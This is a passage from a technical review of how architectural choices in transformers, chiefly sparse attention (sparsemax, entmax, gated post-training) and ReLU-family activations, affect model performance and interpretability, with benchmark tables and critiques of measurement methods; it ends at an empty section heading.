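Circuit sizes can be compared fairly only when both models perform equally well on the task, because a weaker model may have a smaller circuit simply because it does less. The tasks are usually simple, since the models must be able to do them and researchers must be able to check the result, so a replacement that helps with closing quotation marks may not help with anything more complicated. The search for removable parts finds a small circuit but not necessarily the smallest, so an architecture on which the search works better will appear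 to have simpler circuits.

Removing a component can also mislead researchers about what the intact model does. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes earlier work which found that when one component is disabled, later components that are normally dormant sometimes perform its function. The disabled component then appears unnecessary even though the intact model relies on it. A smaller circuit also isn't necessarily easier to understand, since ten connections between polysemantic neurons may be harder to explain than fifty between neurons with one clear meaning each.

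### The error of additive attribution

Another approach is to compare the estimated contribution of each part of a model to an output score with its true effect. Baroni and colleagues did this for GPT-2 Small's attention heads, using estimates made with the normalization frozen. If a replacement reduces the error to zero, analysts no longer need the approximation.

Attribution error is a good measure of whether one specific obstacle to analysis has gone, but it is not a general measure of analyzability. Madsen and colleagues get zero error by putting an additive layer of concepts just before the output, so that each token's score is exactly the sum of the contributions from the concepts and a remainder. But many different sets of contributions can add up to the same score. A score of 5 could be 2 + 3 or 100 − 95, and in the second case both contributions are large and an analyst can learn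 very little from either one alone. An exact sum also doesn't show whether a concept's label is correct, or how earlier layers computed its activation.

### Intervening on the component

The most convincing evidence that someone understands a component is that they can change it and correctly predict what the model will do. In a common version of this test, researchers run the model on two prompts that call for different answers, then rerun it on the first prompt with one component's activity copied from the second. Let $m$ be the score of the first answer minus the score of the second. The effect of the change is

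$$\frac{m_{\text{changed}}-m_{\text{first}}}{m_{\text{second}}-m_{\text{first}}}$$

which is 0 if nothing happens and 1 if the model behaves just as it would on the second prompt. If $m$ is 4 on the first prompt, −4 on the second and 2 after the change, the effect is 0.25.

This test avoids the main weakness of probing because it measures causal effects, but it can still underestimate or overestimate importance. Backup components can hide the importance of the one researchers changed, as they can when someone prunes a circuit. Conversely, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows that changing activations along a direction can affect the output even though the model doesn't normally use that direction for the task.

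A two-number example shows how this can happen. Suppose the first number is 1 for one prompt and −1 for the other, but no later layer uses it. The second number affects the output but is 0 for both prompts, so the activations are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). An analyst takes the first prompt's activation and replaces only the part along the diagonal direction (1, 1) with the corresponding part from the second prompt. The result is (0, −1). The output changes because the second number is now −1, a value it never has on either prompt, and the analyst wrongly concludes that the diagonal direction carries the information.

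Tests of editing a model's behaviour through its features need random controls as much as the other measures do. In one such test by Korznikov and colleagues, random versions of the autoencoders scored 0.73 and the trained ones scored 0.72. If random features allow the same control, successful editing isn't evidence that the trained features are meaningful.

Researchers should measure the gain in analyzability, whatever measure they use, on a model of the same size and training as the one whose cost they report. Schug, for example, compared perplexity on models with up to 4 billion parameters but studied analyzability on a four-layer model trained on simple children's stories. The larger models may be just as easy to analyze, but nobody can tell from that experiment. Researchers should also measure the gain against a standard model analyzed with the best post-hoc tools, since that is what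 an analyst would use without the replacement.

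## Replacing softmax attention with sparse attention

Sparse attention gives many tokens a weight of exactly zero, which softmax never does, so an analyst can rule those tokens out. Engineers also use the name for methods that save computation by limiting each token to attending to a fixed pattern of positions, such as its nearest neighbours. In the methods discussed here, the zeros depend on the text, so the remaining weights are evidence about what a head is doing.

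### Sparsemax and entmax

Martins and Astudillo introduced sparsemax in *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (2016). It treats a list of scores $z$ as a point in space and finds the nearest point $p$ whose coordinates are all nonnegative and sum to one. Such points make up the probability simplex, $\Delta$, so sparsemax is a projection onto the simplex:

$$\mathrm{sparsemax}(z)=\arg\min_{p\in\Delta}\|p-z\|^2$$

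For three tokens, the simplex is a triangle, and each corner puts all the weight on one token. The nearest point often lies on the triangle's boundary, where at least one weight is zero. To find this point, one subtracts the same number $\tau$ from every score and replaces any negative result with zero, choosing $\tau$ so that the weights sum to one.

Sparsemax and softmax both belong to a family of functions called $\alpha$-entmax:

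$$\alpha\text{-entmax}(z)_i=\max\big(0,\,(\alpha-1)z_i-\tau\big)^{1/(\alpha-1)}$$

Setting $\alpha=2$ gives sparsemax, and as $\alpha$ approaches 1 the function turns into softmax. Most experiments use $\alpha=1.5$, which halves the scores, subtracts $\tau$ and squares what is left. For three tokens with scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1, the weights are:

| Function | Threshold $\tau$ | First token | Second token | Third token |
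|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | none | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| 1.5-entmax | −0.23 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| Sparsemax | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |

Sparsemax gives the third token zero weight because its score is below 0.4. With 1.5-entmax, that score would have to fall to about −0.51 before the token's weight reached zero.

Sparsemax always gives zero weight to a token that scores at least 1 point below the top token, and 1.5-entmax always does so for a token at least 2 points below. In the earlier example, where the relevant token scored 5 points above 999 others, either function would give it 100 percent of the weight, compared with 13 percent under softmax.

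Entmax weights still sum to one, however, so entmax doesn't remove the main cause of attention sinks.

### Why the threshold made entmax slow

Softmax needs only the sum of the exponentials to normalize its weights, and a GPU can build up that sum while it reads the keys block by block. FlashAttention, the standard fast implementation, relies on this. The entmax threshold is harder to compute because it depends on which tokens score above it. A program can find it by sorting the scores, which is slow on a GPU, or by guessing a value, adding up the resulting weights and adjusting the guess. Every new guess requires another pass over all the keys. For 4,096 tokens and $\alpha=1.5$, bisection, which halves the range of possible values with each guess, needs about ten passes to get within 0.001 of the threshold.

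*ADASPLASH-2* (Gonçalves, Pitorro et al., 2026) introduces a much better first guess for $\tau$. Its program counts how many scores fall into each of eight bins, keeps the counts in the GPU's fastest memory, and estimates $\tau$ from the counts alone. The estimate is off by less than the width of one bin, and one or two further passes usually correct it.

The program also saves time by skipping any 64-by-64 block of the attention matrix that contains only zeros. Its speed therefore depends on block sparsity, the share of such blocks. In tests on one type of GPU, it matched or beat FlashAttention-2 when block sparsity was above roughly 60 percent, and was more than twice as fast at the highest levels. Scattered zeros don't help, because the GPU must still process any block that contains even one nonzero weight.

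A trained model may gain less than these tests suggest. Gonçalves and colleagues also timed their program at sparsity levels taken from one layer of a real 1-billion-parameter model, but they chose that layer for its high block sparsity. Half of that model's heads were still fairly dense at 4,096 tokens and became sparser only on longer texts.

### What entmax costs in performance

Sparse attention has seemed to do little harm to output quality since the first experiments on transformers. In *Adaptively Sparse Transformers*, Correia, Niculae and Martins (2019) trained six-layer translation models with entmax on four language pairs and measured quality with BLEU, which scores overlap with a human translation. On their largest dataset, English to German, the softmax model scored 26.02, the 1.5-entmax model 25.89, and a model that learned a separate $\alpha$ for each head 26.93. Across all four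 pairs, the sparse models scored higher than softmax in seven of eight comparisons, mostly by less than half a point. Training ran at 90 percent of softmax's speed with 1.5-entmax and at 75 percent with the learned $\alpha$.

The learned values of $\alpha$ suggest that some heads work better with dense attention. In the encoder, which processes the source sentence, some heads ended up close to sparsemax and others between softmax and 1.5-entmax. Heads in the decoder, which generates the translation, generally learned denser attention. The decoder resembles a modern language model because it can attend only to earlier tokens. Correia and colleagues conclude that making every head sparse may not be the best design.

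In *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) tested sparse attention on language modelling rather than translation. They trained models with 420 million parameters on 7 billion tokens, in sequences of 2,048 tokens. On scientific papers of that length, perplexity was 16.85 with 1.5-entmax and 17.10 with softmax. The difference is 0.015 nats, about the same as the difference between Zhao and colleagues' two copies of one model. On texts eight times as long, perplexity was 10.07 with entmax and 12.71 with softmax. That difference is 0.23 nats, which is far too large to be noise.

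Entmax can also fail on long texts, because the scores spread out as the number of tokens grows and a fixed cutoff then removes tokens that matter. Vasylenko and colleagues trained small models to look up stored items in sequences of 64 tokens and tested them on sequences 256 times as long. Accuracy was 80.2 percent with softmax and 66.8 percent with fixed entmax. Multiplying the scores by $\delta+\beta(\log n)^\gamma$ before applying entmax raised accuracy to 99.0 percent. Here $n$ is the length of the text, and each head learns how to set $\beta$ and $\gamma$.

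### The cost depends on the position encoding

How a transformer represents the order of its tokens matters a great deal for entmax. Many current models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions. As a result, the score between two tokens rises and falls with the distance between them. A dip that would only make a weight smaller under softmax can push the score below entmax's threshold and make the weight zero, so a head may be unable to attend to tokens at certain distances.

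Vasylenko and colleagues used an encoding called NAPE, which gives half of the attention heads no position information. In the other half, it subtracts a penalty from the attention scores that grows steadily with distance. With entmax, this penalty means those heads give exactly zero weight to tokens beyond a certain distance, while the heads without it can still retrieve distant tokens by their content.

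Gonçalves and colleagues tested both encodings with both kinds of attention. They trained models of 350 million and 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens each, using 1.5-entmax. They also trained 1-billion-parameter versions that spent the last fifth of training on texts of up to 32,000 tokens, and tested these on RULER, a set of 13 long-text tasks. All of the numbers below are averages over tasks, in percent:

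| Attention and position encoding | Nine short tasks, 350M | Nine short tasks, 1B | RULER at 4K tokens, 1B | RULER at 32K tokens, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, rotary | 47.3 | 52.5 | 51.4 | 27.3 |
| Entmax, rotary | 47.7 | 51.2 | 49.3 | 23.4 |
| Softmax, NAPE | 47.1 | 53.0 | 48.1 | 36.8 |
| Entmax, NAPE | 48.1 | 53.1 | 54.7 | 39.4 |

On the short tasks at 1 billion parameters, entmax was 1.3 points behind softmax with rotary encoding and 0.1 points ahead with NAPE. The variation between seeds that Zhao and colleagues measured implies a standard deviation of about 0.3 points for the difference between two single runs. Their tasks were different, so this is only a rough guide, but by that standard the deficit is probably real and the lead is too small to distinguish from noise. At 350 million parameters, entmax was slightly ahead even with rotary encoding, so an experiment at only that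 size would have missed the deficit.

Judging a component in isolation can be misleading, as the RULER results at 4,000 tokens show. Compared with the usual combination of softmax and rotary encoding, switching only to entmax lowers the score by 2.1 points and switching only to NAPE lowers it by 3.3, so a researcher who tried the changes one at a time would have rejected both. Making both changes together raises the score by 3.3 points.

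The effect of a replacement on capability therefore depends on the rest of the model, so one can't measure it once and apply the result to other models. Engineers chose the other parts of the standard transformer to work well with softmax, so testing entmax in an otherwise unchanged model partly measures how poorly it fits those parts. The opposite mistake is to choose the other parts to suit the new component and then compare the result with an arbitrary standard model. Here entmax with NAPE has the highest average in every column, so it beats even the better softmax model in each. But it does much worse on some tasks. On one that requires finding the right entry among many similar ones, it scored 12.2 percent at 4,000 tokens, while softmax with rotary encoding scored 62.2 percent.

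### Exact zeros during text generation

When a language model generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a KV cache. With long texts, it spends much of its time reading this cache, so many methods read only part of it. *EntmaxKV* (Duarte, Couceiro and Treviso, 2026) proves that if a head skips some tokens and rescales the other weights to sum to one, the error in its output is at most $2B\delta$, where $\delta$ is the total weight of the skipped tokens and $B$ is an upper limit on the length of the value vectors. With softmax, $\delta$ is always positive, but with entmax it is zero as long as the head reads every token above the threshold, so the output is exact.

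Their program divides the cache into pages and keeps a short summary of the keys in each one. It uses the summaries to predict which pages contain tokens above the threshold, and reads only those pages. At a million tokens, it ran up to 2.88 times as fast as full softmax attention and 5.5 times as fast as full entmax attention. This speed could give companies a reason to adopt entmax even if they don't plan to analyze their models.

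The same theorem helps analysts, who also want to leave tokens out. Ignoring zero-weight tokens introduces no error with entmax, and for softmax the theorem bounds the error from ignoring tokens. Gonçalves, Vasylenko, Duarte and their colleagues were mainly interested in speed and long texts. Their experiments are good evidence that replacing softmax with entmax has little downside, but they didn't test whether people could explain the resulting models more easily.

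### Making a finished model sparse

Researchers can convert a trained softmax model to sparse attention instead of training a sparse model from scratch. Gonçalves and colleagues switched their 1-billion-parameter softmax model, which used NAPE, to entmax after training. Its average on the short tasks fell from 53.0 to 42.2 percent, but training on 2 billion more tokens, 4 percent of the original amount, brought it back to 53.0.

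Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, made finished models far sparser. They kept softmax and added a gate to every attention edge, which is a connection from one token to another within a head. The gate $g_{ij}$ is either 0 or 1, and the model draws it at random with a probability that depends on the query and the key:

$$g_{ij}\sim\mathrm{Bernoulli}\big(\mathrm{sigmoid}(q_i\cdot k_j)\big),\qquad \mathrm{out}_i=W_O\sum_{j\le i}g_{ij}\,\alpha_{ij}\,v_j$$

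The $\alpha_{ij}$ are the ordinary softmax weights. Training then minimizes the expected number of open gates while it keeps the loss $L$ at or below a target:

$$\max_{\lambda>0}\;\min_{\theta}\;\Big[\sum\mathrm{sigmoid}(q_i\cdot k_j)+\lambda\,(L-L_{\text{target}})\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, and the sum runs over every edge in every layer. When the loss is below the target, $\lambda$ shrinks and training closes more gates. When the loss rises above the target, $\lambda$ grows and training prioritizes lowering the loss. Researchers therefore only have to choose the target loss, and training determines how sparse the model becomes.

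Draye and colleagues applied this method to GPT-2 Small and to OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, which took 7 and 14 days respectively on a single GPU. GPT-2 kept 0.22 percent of its attention edges and OLMo kept 0.44 percent. Loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50 for GPT-2 and from 2.25 to about 2.29 for OLMo. OLMo kept most of its performance on a set of standard tasks.

They describe this as no loss of performance, which slightly overstates the result. On the refitted Chinchilla curve, a gap of 0.04 nats at a loss of 2.25 gives a compute multiplier of about 1.6. OLMo's training text and tokenizer differ from those behind the curve, so the true multiplier could be quite different, but the extra compute is unlikely to be negligible. For GPT-2, the multiplier would be only about 1.07.

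The number of edges these percentages represent also depends on the length of the text. GPT-2 processed only 64 tokens at a time, which gives each head 2,080 possible edges, and 0.22 percent of those is about 5. OLMo processed 512 tokens, so its 0.44 percent is about one edge per token in each head. Draye and colleagues also tested a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on texts of 8,192 tokens. It kept about 0.4 percent of its edges and did as well as a dense version on two retrieval tests. At that length, 0.4 percent is about 16 edges per token, which is many more than in OLMo but may still be readable.

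A head can close all its gates and output nothing, which is impossible with entmax. Attention sinks mostly disappeared as a result. In the sparse GPT-2, heads gave weight to the first token mainly in the first three layers, and almost none from the sixth layer on. A closed gate stops a token from contributing its value, but the token's score still enters the softmax and can reduce the weights of other tokens. An analyst can therefore ignore a zero-weight token in an entmax model more safely than a token behind a closed gate.

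### The effect on circuits

Draye and colleagues then measured how many parts of each model they needed to explain its behaviour. They ranked attention heads by the effect of replacing each head's activity with its activity from a different prompt. They then froze all but the top-ranked heads and counted how many they had to leave unfrozen to preserve 90 percent of the model's preference for the right answer. They did the same for edges.

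On a task that required copying a letter from earlier in the text, the sparse GPT-2 needed 9 heads, while the original needed 61. Across all the tasks, which included picking the right name to end a sentence and completing the documentation of a function, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges than the originals.

Some reduction in circuit edges was almost inevitable because the sparse GPT-2 has about 450 times fewer edges overall. The reduction in heads is more informative, though many heads in the sparse model are almost entirely inactive.

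A test with post-hoc tools is more convincing because it shows that the change helps with an analysis people already do. Draye and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders, which approximate a model's MLPs with sparse features, on both versions of GPT-2. They identified the attention heads that carry the influence of one feature on another. Accounting for 90 percent of that influence took 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens in the sparse model. The computation for each prompt took minutes instead of hours.

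According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the method's main limitation is that it requires fine-tuning a trained model. That seems minor, since one GPU can do it in two weeks. A more serious limitation is that the sparse model works differently from the original. On two tasks, only 40 to 50 percent of the most important heads were the same in both versions of GPT-2. The attention edges overlapped by 5 to 10 percent, compared with 2 to 5 percent for randomly matched heads. People can't learn how an existing model works by studying its sparse version, so the method is useful only if they use the sparse version in place of the original.

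### Does sparse attention show which words matter?

Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) argued in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* that attention weights should not be read as a list of the words that led to a decision, even when sparse attention makes that list shorter and seemingly easier to understand. Each weight applies to an internal vector at some position, and earlier layers have already mixed information from other words into that vector. A head that attends only to the fifth position may therefore be using information from the whole sentence.

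They tested this on two kinds of small binary text classifiers, a bidirectional LSTM and a transformer with two layers and one head. The texts were film reviews from IMDb and SST and newsgroup posts from 20News.

The first test measured how many words influence each internal vector, on a scale from 0 (a single word) to 1 (all words equally). Replacing softmax with sparsemax in the transformer lowered the average from 0.76 to 0.72 on IMDb, from 0.48 to 0.46 on 20News and from 0.73 to 0.63 on SST. Sparse attention therefore reduced the number of influential words slightly, but each vector still depended on many.

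They also compared the ranking of positions by attention weight with a ranking by importance. They measured importance by the gradient (how strongly the output responds to a small change) and by how much the output changed when they removed the position. The table gives the rank correlations for the transformer, first with softmax and then with sparsemax. A value of 1 means the rankings agree completely, and 0 means they are unrelated.

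| Importance of | Measured by | IMDb | 20News | SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal vectors | Gradient | 0.76 → 0.92 | 0.62 → 0.76 | 0.89 → 0.88 |
| Internal vectors | Removal | 0.10 → 0.19 | 0.05 → 0.15 | 0.16 → 0.25 |
| Input words | Gradient | 0.67 → 0.44 | 0.54 → 0.47 | 0.72 → 0.67 |
| Input words | Removal | 0.20 → 0.21 | 0.05 → 0.14 | 0.33 → 0.30 |

Sparsemax mostly made attention a better guide to which internal vectors matter. As a guide to which words matter, attention got worse when importance was measured by gradients and stayed about as good when it was measured by removing words. These results support the claim that sparse attention doesn't identify a few influential words. They are weaker evidence that sparsity makes attention a worse guide to influential words, since only the gradient measure showed a decline.

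Another of their arguments is inconsistent as printed. They say that importance spreads over more words as attention becomes sparser, and cite negative correlations between this spread and a setting that controls sparsity. But they define a higher setting as sparser attention, so negative correlations would mean that importance becomes more concentrated. Either the signs of the correlations or the conclusion must be wrong.

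Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, had reached a more favourable view with a different test. They passed a few words from the text to a very simple second model, which predicted the first model's decision from those words alone. They report that words chosen by attention worked better than words chosen by gradients or by removal, and Meister and colleagues acknowledge that sparsity helped in this test. The sparse classifiers' accuracy was also within a percentage point of the softmax classifier's on all five datasets.

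The two results are compatible because the tests measure different things. If a review contains the word "terrible", anyone who sees that word will guess that the model called the review negative, whether or not the model relied on the word. The guessing game shows that the chosen words are informative about the model's decision, while Meister and colleagues asked whether the model had used those words.

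### Do smaller circuits answer the objection?

Circuit size and the importance of input words are different measures, so the circuits that Draye and colleagues found don't settle this dispute. A circuit can have five edges that all read from one position, while the vector at that position depends on twenty words. Gao and colleagues caution that circuit size is only a proxy for interpretability. They checked the circuits for three tasks by hand, and each took a researcher about a day.

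One of Draye and colleagues' examples illustrates the objection. They prompted the sparse GPT-2 for the opposite of "large". Five edges from the position of "large" to the end of the prompt carried 80 percent of the influence of the "large" features on the answer, "small". When they traced what made those edges active, they found that the keys at the position of "large" depended on features for "opposite" as well as "large". The attention pattern alone would not have shown the role of "opposite", which they found because they also had transcoders.

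However, their method goes further than the one Meister and colleagues criticized, because it makes attention sparse in every layer. Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between positions, so an analyst can trace which words could have reached a given vector when there are few edges. Tracing is easier than in a dense model but still not trivial. On a 64-token text, the sparse GPT-2 has about 660 open edges across its 144 heads, or about 10 per token, and a chain of these edges can connect many words.

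A direct test would be to repeat Meister and colleagues' measurements on these models. Researchers could trace the open edges back from an answer, list the words that can reach it, and check whether removing the other words leaves the answer unchanged. They would have to hold the gates and softmax weights fixed for part of the test, because removing a word can also change which gates open. If the lists were short and accurate, sparse attention would identify the few words an answer depends on, as its supporters originally hoped.

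## Choosing ReLU instead of GELU or SwiGLU

ReLU lets an analyst rule out neurons, as sparse attention does for tokens. It is a less unusual change than sparse attention because the original transformer used ReLU. GELU became popular later, and most recent language models use SwiGLU, which adds a second set of input weights to the MLP. People who favour going back to ReLU tend to combine the claims that it reduces performance only slightly, makes activations sparse, and makes a model easier to interpret. The evidence for the last claim is much weaker than for the other two.

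### What exact zeros do for an analyst

Take a layer with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and four neurons whose contributions add up to a single output. When the inputs are 2 and 1, the neurons contribute the following:

| Neuron | What it reads | Reading | Output weight | Contribution with ReLU | Contribution with GELU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $x_1$ | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.954 |
| B | $x_1-x_2$ | 1 | −1 | −1 | −0.841 |
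| C | $x_2-x_1$ | −1 | 2 | 0 | −0.317 |
| D | $-2x_2$ | −2 | 1 | 0 | −0.046 |
| Total | | | | 1 | 0.750 |

With ReLU, an analyst can ignore C and D. The other two neurons give $x_1-(x_1-x_2)$, so the layer outputs $x_2$. This holds whenever $x_1>x_2>0$, because the same two neurons are active for all those inputs. If $x_2$ rises above $x_1$, B switches off, C switches on, and the output becomes $2x_2-x_1$. Between these switching points, or kinks, the layer is exactly linear.

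With GELU, crossing off C and D would give 1.11 instead of 0.75. The GELU layer also has no simple formula. Doubling both inputs doubles the ReLU layer's output but multiplies the GELU layer's output by 2.6.

The linear formulas are less helpful in a real layer, where 3,072 neurons allow up to $2^{3072}$ patterns of active and inactive neurons, each with its own formula. ReLU therefore lets an analyst describe the layer exactly for one input and others very close to it, but not for all inputs.

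### Gates and squares

SwiGLU is harder to analyze than GELU because each neuron reads the input twice:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=W_{\text{out}}\big[\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}x)\odot W_{\text{up}}x\big],\qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z)=z\cdot\mathrm{sigmoid}(z)$$

SiLU, also called Swish, is a smooth curve much like GELU. The neuron applies SiLU to one reading, the gate, and multiplies the result by the other reading to get its activation. If the gate reading is 2 and the other is 3, the activation is about 5.3. If the other is −3, the activation is about −5.3 and the neuron pushes the output in the opposite direction. With a gate reading of −2, the same values of 3 and −3 give activations of about −0.7 and 0.7. To explain such a neuron, an analyst has to work out what both readings detect and what each combination of signs does.

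ReGLU keeps the gate but uses ReLU as its activation function. A ReGLU neuron contributes exactly zero when its gate's pre-activation is negative, but an active neuron's value is still the product of two linear projections of the input.

Squared ReLU, $\max(0,z)^2$, is a compromise. *Primer* (So et al., 2021) found it through an automated search for more efficient transformers and notes that it is equivalent to ReGLU with the same weights for both input projections. An analyst gets exact zeros and has only one projection per neuron to explain. However, an active neuron's output is no longer the sum of the separate contributions from earlier components. If two components add 1 and 2 to a neuron's input, the activation is 9, although separately they would have produced 1 and 4.

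| Activation function | Exact zeros | Linear between kinks | Readings per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | yes | yes | 1 |
| Squared ReLU | yes | no | 1 |
| ReGLU | yes | no | 2 |
| GELU | no | no | 1 |
| SwiGLU | no | no | 2 |

### The gate matters more than the smooth curve

Plain ReLU costs almost nothing compared with GELU, but it does cost something compared with SwiGLU. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, compared these functions in models that learned to fill in deleted stretches of text. Gated layers have three weight matrices instead of two, so Shazeer reduced their neurons from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep parameters and operations equal. Narang and colleagues tested most of the same functions at 223 million parameters. The final losses were:

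| Activation function | Shazeer | Narang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.677 | 1.865 |
| GELU | 1.679 | 1.863 |
| ReGLU (gate with ReLU) | 1.645 | 1.832 |
| GEGLU (gate with GELU) | 1.633 | 1.807 |

Without a gate, ReLU and GELU give practically the same loss. Adding a gate lowers the loss by about 0.03 even with ReLU inside it, and switching the function inside the gate to GELU lowers it by another 0.01 to 0.025. Only Shazeer's figures cover SwiGLU here, and they put its loss at 1.636. Even a gated layer with no activation function beat plain ReLU. Shazeer had no explanation for why gates help.

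So et al. thought squared ReLU was better than the gated variants. Their full design used 4.2 times less compute to reach the same loss as a standard 500-million-parameter model. But it also added small convolutions to the attention layers, so the saving can't all be attributed to squared ReLU.

Two studies that trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens seem to disagree about plain ReLU. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2023), in *ReLU Strikes Back*, found that it performed about as well as GELU and SiLU, though the smooth functions were sometimes slightly better. They say slightly longer training would close the gap, but they didn't measure how much longer. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *ReLU² Wins*, found that plain ReLU was consistently worse than SwiGLU, while ReGLU and squared ReLU came within 1 percent of it. The results probably differ because Mirzadeh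 and colleagues compared ReLU with smooth functions that had no gate, whereas SwiGLU has one.

The difference between ReLU and SiLU is small when both models have a gate. *Sparsing Law* (Luo, Song et al., 2024) compares pairs of gated models trained at five sizes from 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. On average, the ReLU versions scored 0.3 points lower than the SiLU versions on commonsense tasks and 0.6 points higher on reading comprehension. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (Cetin, Peluchetti et al., 2026) compares a similar pair with 1.5 billion parameters. The ReLU model had a loss of 2.255 and an average task accuracy of 46.4 percent, compared with 2.240 and 47.1 percent for the SiLU model.

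Closing that 0.015-nat gap would take about 20 percent more compute, according to the refitted Chinchilla curve. But Zhao and colleagues' two copies of the same model also differed by 0.015 nats, so a single pair of runs can't show whether the gap is real.

### The cost at larger scale

The largest comparison comes from NVIDIA. Loshchilov and Ginsburg (2026), in *Training nGPT*, compared squared ReLU with SwiGLU at six sizes from 1 to 30 billion parameters, with equal parameters and operations. SwiGLU had the lower loss every time. One can convert the gaps in training loss into compute with their own estimate of the scaling curve, in which loss falls as compute to the power 0.054:

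| Total parameters | Training tokens | Loss with squared ReLU | Loss with SwiGLU | Extra compute to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 88 billion | 1.995 | 1.986 | 8% |
| 4 billion | 215 billion | 1.757 | 1.749 | 10% |
| 14 billion | 560 billion | 1.577 | 1.563 | 19% |
| 30 billion | 1,000 billion | 1.468 | 1.454 | 20% |

SwiGLU also ran up to 5 percent slower, so Loshchilov and Ginsburg put its net advantage at 15 to 20 percent. They recommend SwiGLU for their design.

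The growing gap suggests that the compute multiplier for squared ReLU rises with scale, although the gap was larger at 2 billion parameters than at 4 billion. These models are also far from standard transformers. They are mixture-of-experts models that combine attention with Mamba layers (another way of passing information between positions), and they rescale their weight and activation vectors to length one. The comparison changes both the gate and the curve, so it doesn't show how ReGLU would have done. In the smaller experiments, ReGLU recovered more than half of the difference between plain ReLU and the best gated function.

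### Released models

SwiGLU is the most common choice in recent language models, according to *PowLU* (2026), and both Llama and Qwen use it. But SwiGLU's output can grow quadratically for large inputs, and the resulting extreme values can make training unstable. Squared ReLU also grows quadratically, so it offers no obvious protection against this.

NVIDIA is the main exception. Its report *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a model with 31.6 billion parameters that uses squared ReLU in its expert layers. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a model in the same family with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active for each token. Ultra probably uses squared ReLU too, because Loshchilov and Ginsburg treat it as part of the Nemotron 3 architecture. Among older models, Meta's OPT used plain ReLU.

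These models show that a large model with exact zeros in its MLPs can be competitive, but NVIDIA might have done slightly better with SwiGLU than with squared ReLU.

### How many neurons are inactive

Networks with ReLU become sparse even when they aren't trained to be. In *BitSparse*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) observed this in a small model with squared ReLU. About half of the activations were zero at the start of training, as expected with random weights, and the share quickly rose to 82 percent. They also measured Nemotron-H, an earlier NVIDIA model. The table combines their results with measurements by Mirzadeh and colleagues (OPT) and Cetin and colleagues (the 1.5-billion-parameter model).

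| Model | Activation function | Share of exact zeros |
|---|---|---|
| OPT, 1.3 billion parameters | ReLU | 96% |
| OPT, 6.7 billion | ReLU | 97% |
| Cetin and colleagues' model, 1.5 billion | ReGLU | 84% |
| Zhu and colleagues' small model, 162 million | squared ReLU | 82% |
| Nemotron-H, 8 billion | squared ReLU | 93% |

The two squared-ReLU models differ in design and training as well as size, so comparing them reveals little about the effect of scale. Luo and colleagues tested that effect more carefully by estimating the share of active neurons that each model would approach with unlimited training data. In the ReLU models, that share rose by only 1.7 percentage points from 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. More training data made the ReLU models sparser and the SiLU models less sparse.

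Luo and colleagues estimated a sparsity limit of 93.5 percent, or 6.5 percent of neurons active, for a model with 2.4 billion parameters. This isn't comparable with the table because they also counted weakly contributing neurons as inactive, provided that ignoring them all raised perplexity by no more than 1 percent. In a model with 0.8 billion parameters, the share of active neurons was 61 percent lower under that definition than when only exact zeros counted as inactive. If the same ratio applied at 2.4 billion, about 17 percent of neurons would be nonzero, close to the 16 percent in Cetin and colleagues' model.

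Zhang and colleagues found that sparsity may increase in larger models. They converted LLaMA-2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters from SwiGLU to ReGLU, and the larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for the same error.

SwiGLU models are also sparse in a looser sense. In the original LLaMA-2 7B, ignoring the 70 percent of neurons with the weakest outputs lowered task performance by only about 1 percent, but ignoring 95 percent lowered it by more than 5 percent. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) reports that larger Gemma, LLaMA and Qwen models generally tolerate more of this pruning. An analyst of a SwiGLU model can therefore leave out many neurons, but only as an approximation. At 70 percent sparsity, the combined output of the neurons that Zhang and colleagues ignored was about a fifth as large as the whole layer's.

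Exact zeros also save memory and sometimes time. Zhu and colleagues reduced the memory that Nemotron-H needs per token during training by 30 percent by storing only the nonzero activations, without changing any values. Speed gains are harder because GPUs process scattered zeros inefficiently. Cetin and colleagues used special programs to make a 2-billion-parameter model 20.5 percent faster, but only after training it to be much sparser than ReLU alone would make it. The same programs slowed down a model with ordinary ReLU sparsity.

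### Dead neurons

ReLU has a slope of zero for negative inputs, so a neuron that gets a negative input on every token receives no training signal and may output zero for the rest of training. An analyst can easily deal with these dead neurons by deleting them, but they waste parameters.

The problem gets worse when researchers try to get more zero activations. Cetin and colleagues added a penalty on activation size, which reduced the average number of active neurons per layer from 911 to 29 out of 5,632. More than 30 percent of the neurons died. Task accuracy barely changed, but the loss rose from 2.255 to 2.297. Making up that increase would take about 1.7 times the compute on the refitted Chinchilla curve, though Cetin and colleagues call it negligible.

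Dead neurons probably didn't cause that increase. In another run, Cetin and colleagues moved the incoming weights of dead neurons slightly toward fresh random values after every training step. This revived nearly all of them, but the loss was 2.298.

Some of the "dead" neurons may have been useful. The researchers counted a neuron as dead if it did not activate during one training step, about a million tokens. Elhage and colleagues guessed that some features appear less often than that, so a neuron devoted to one of them would look dead most of the time.

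### Converting a finished model

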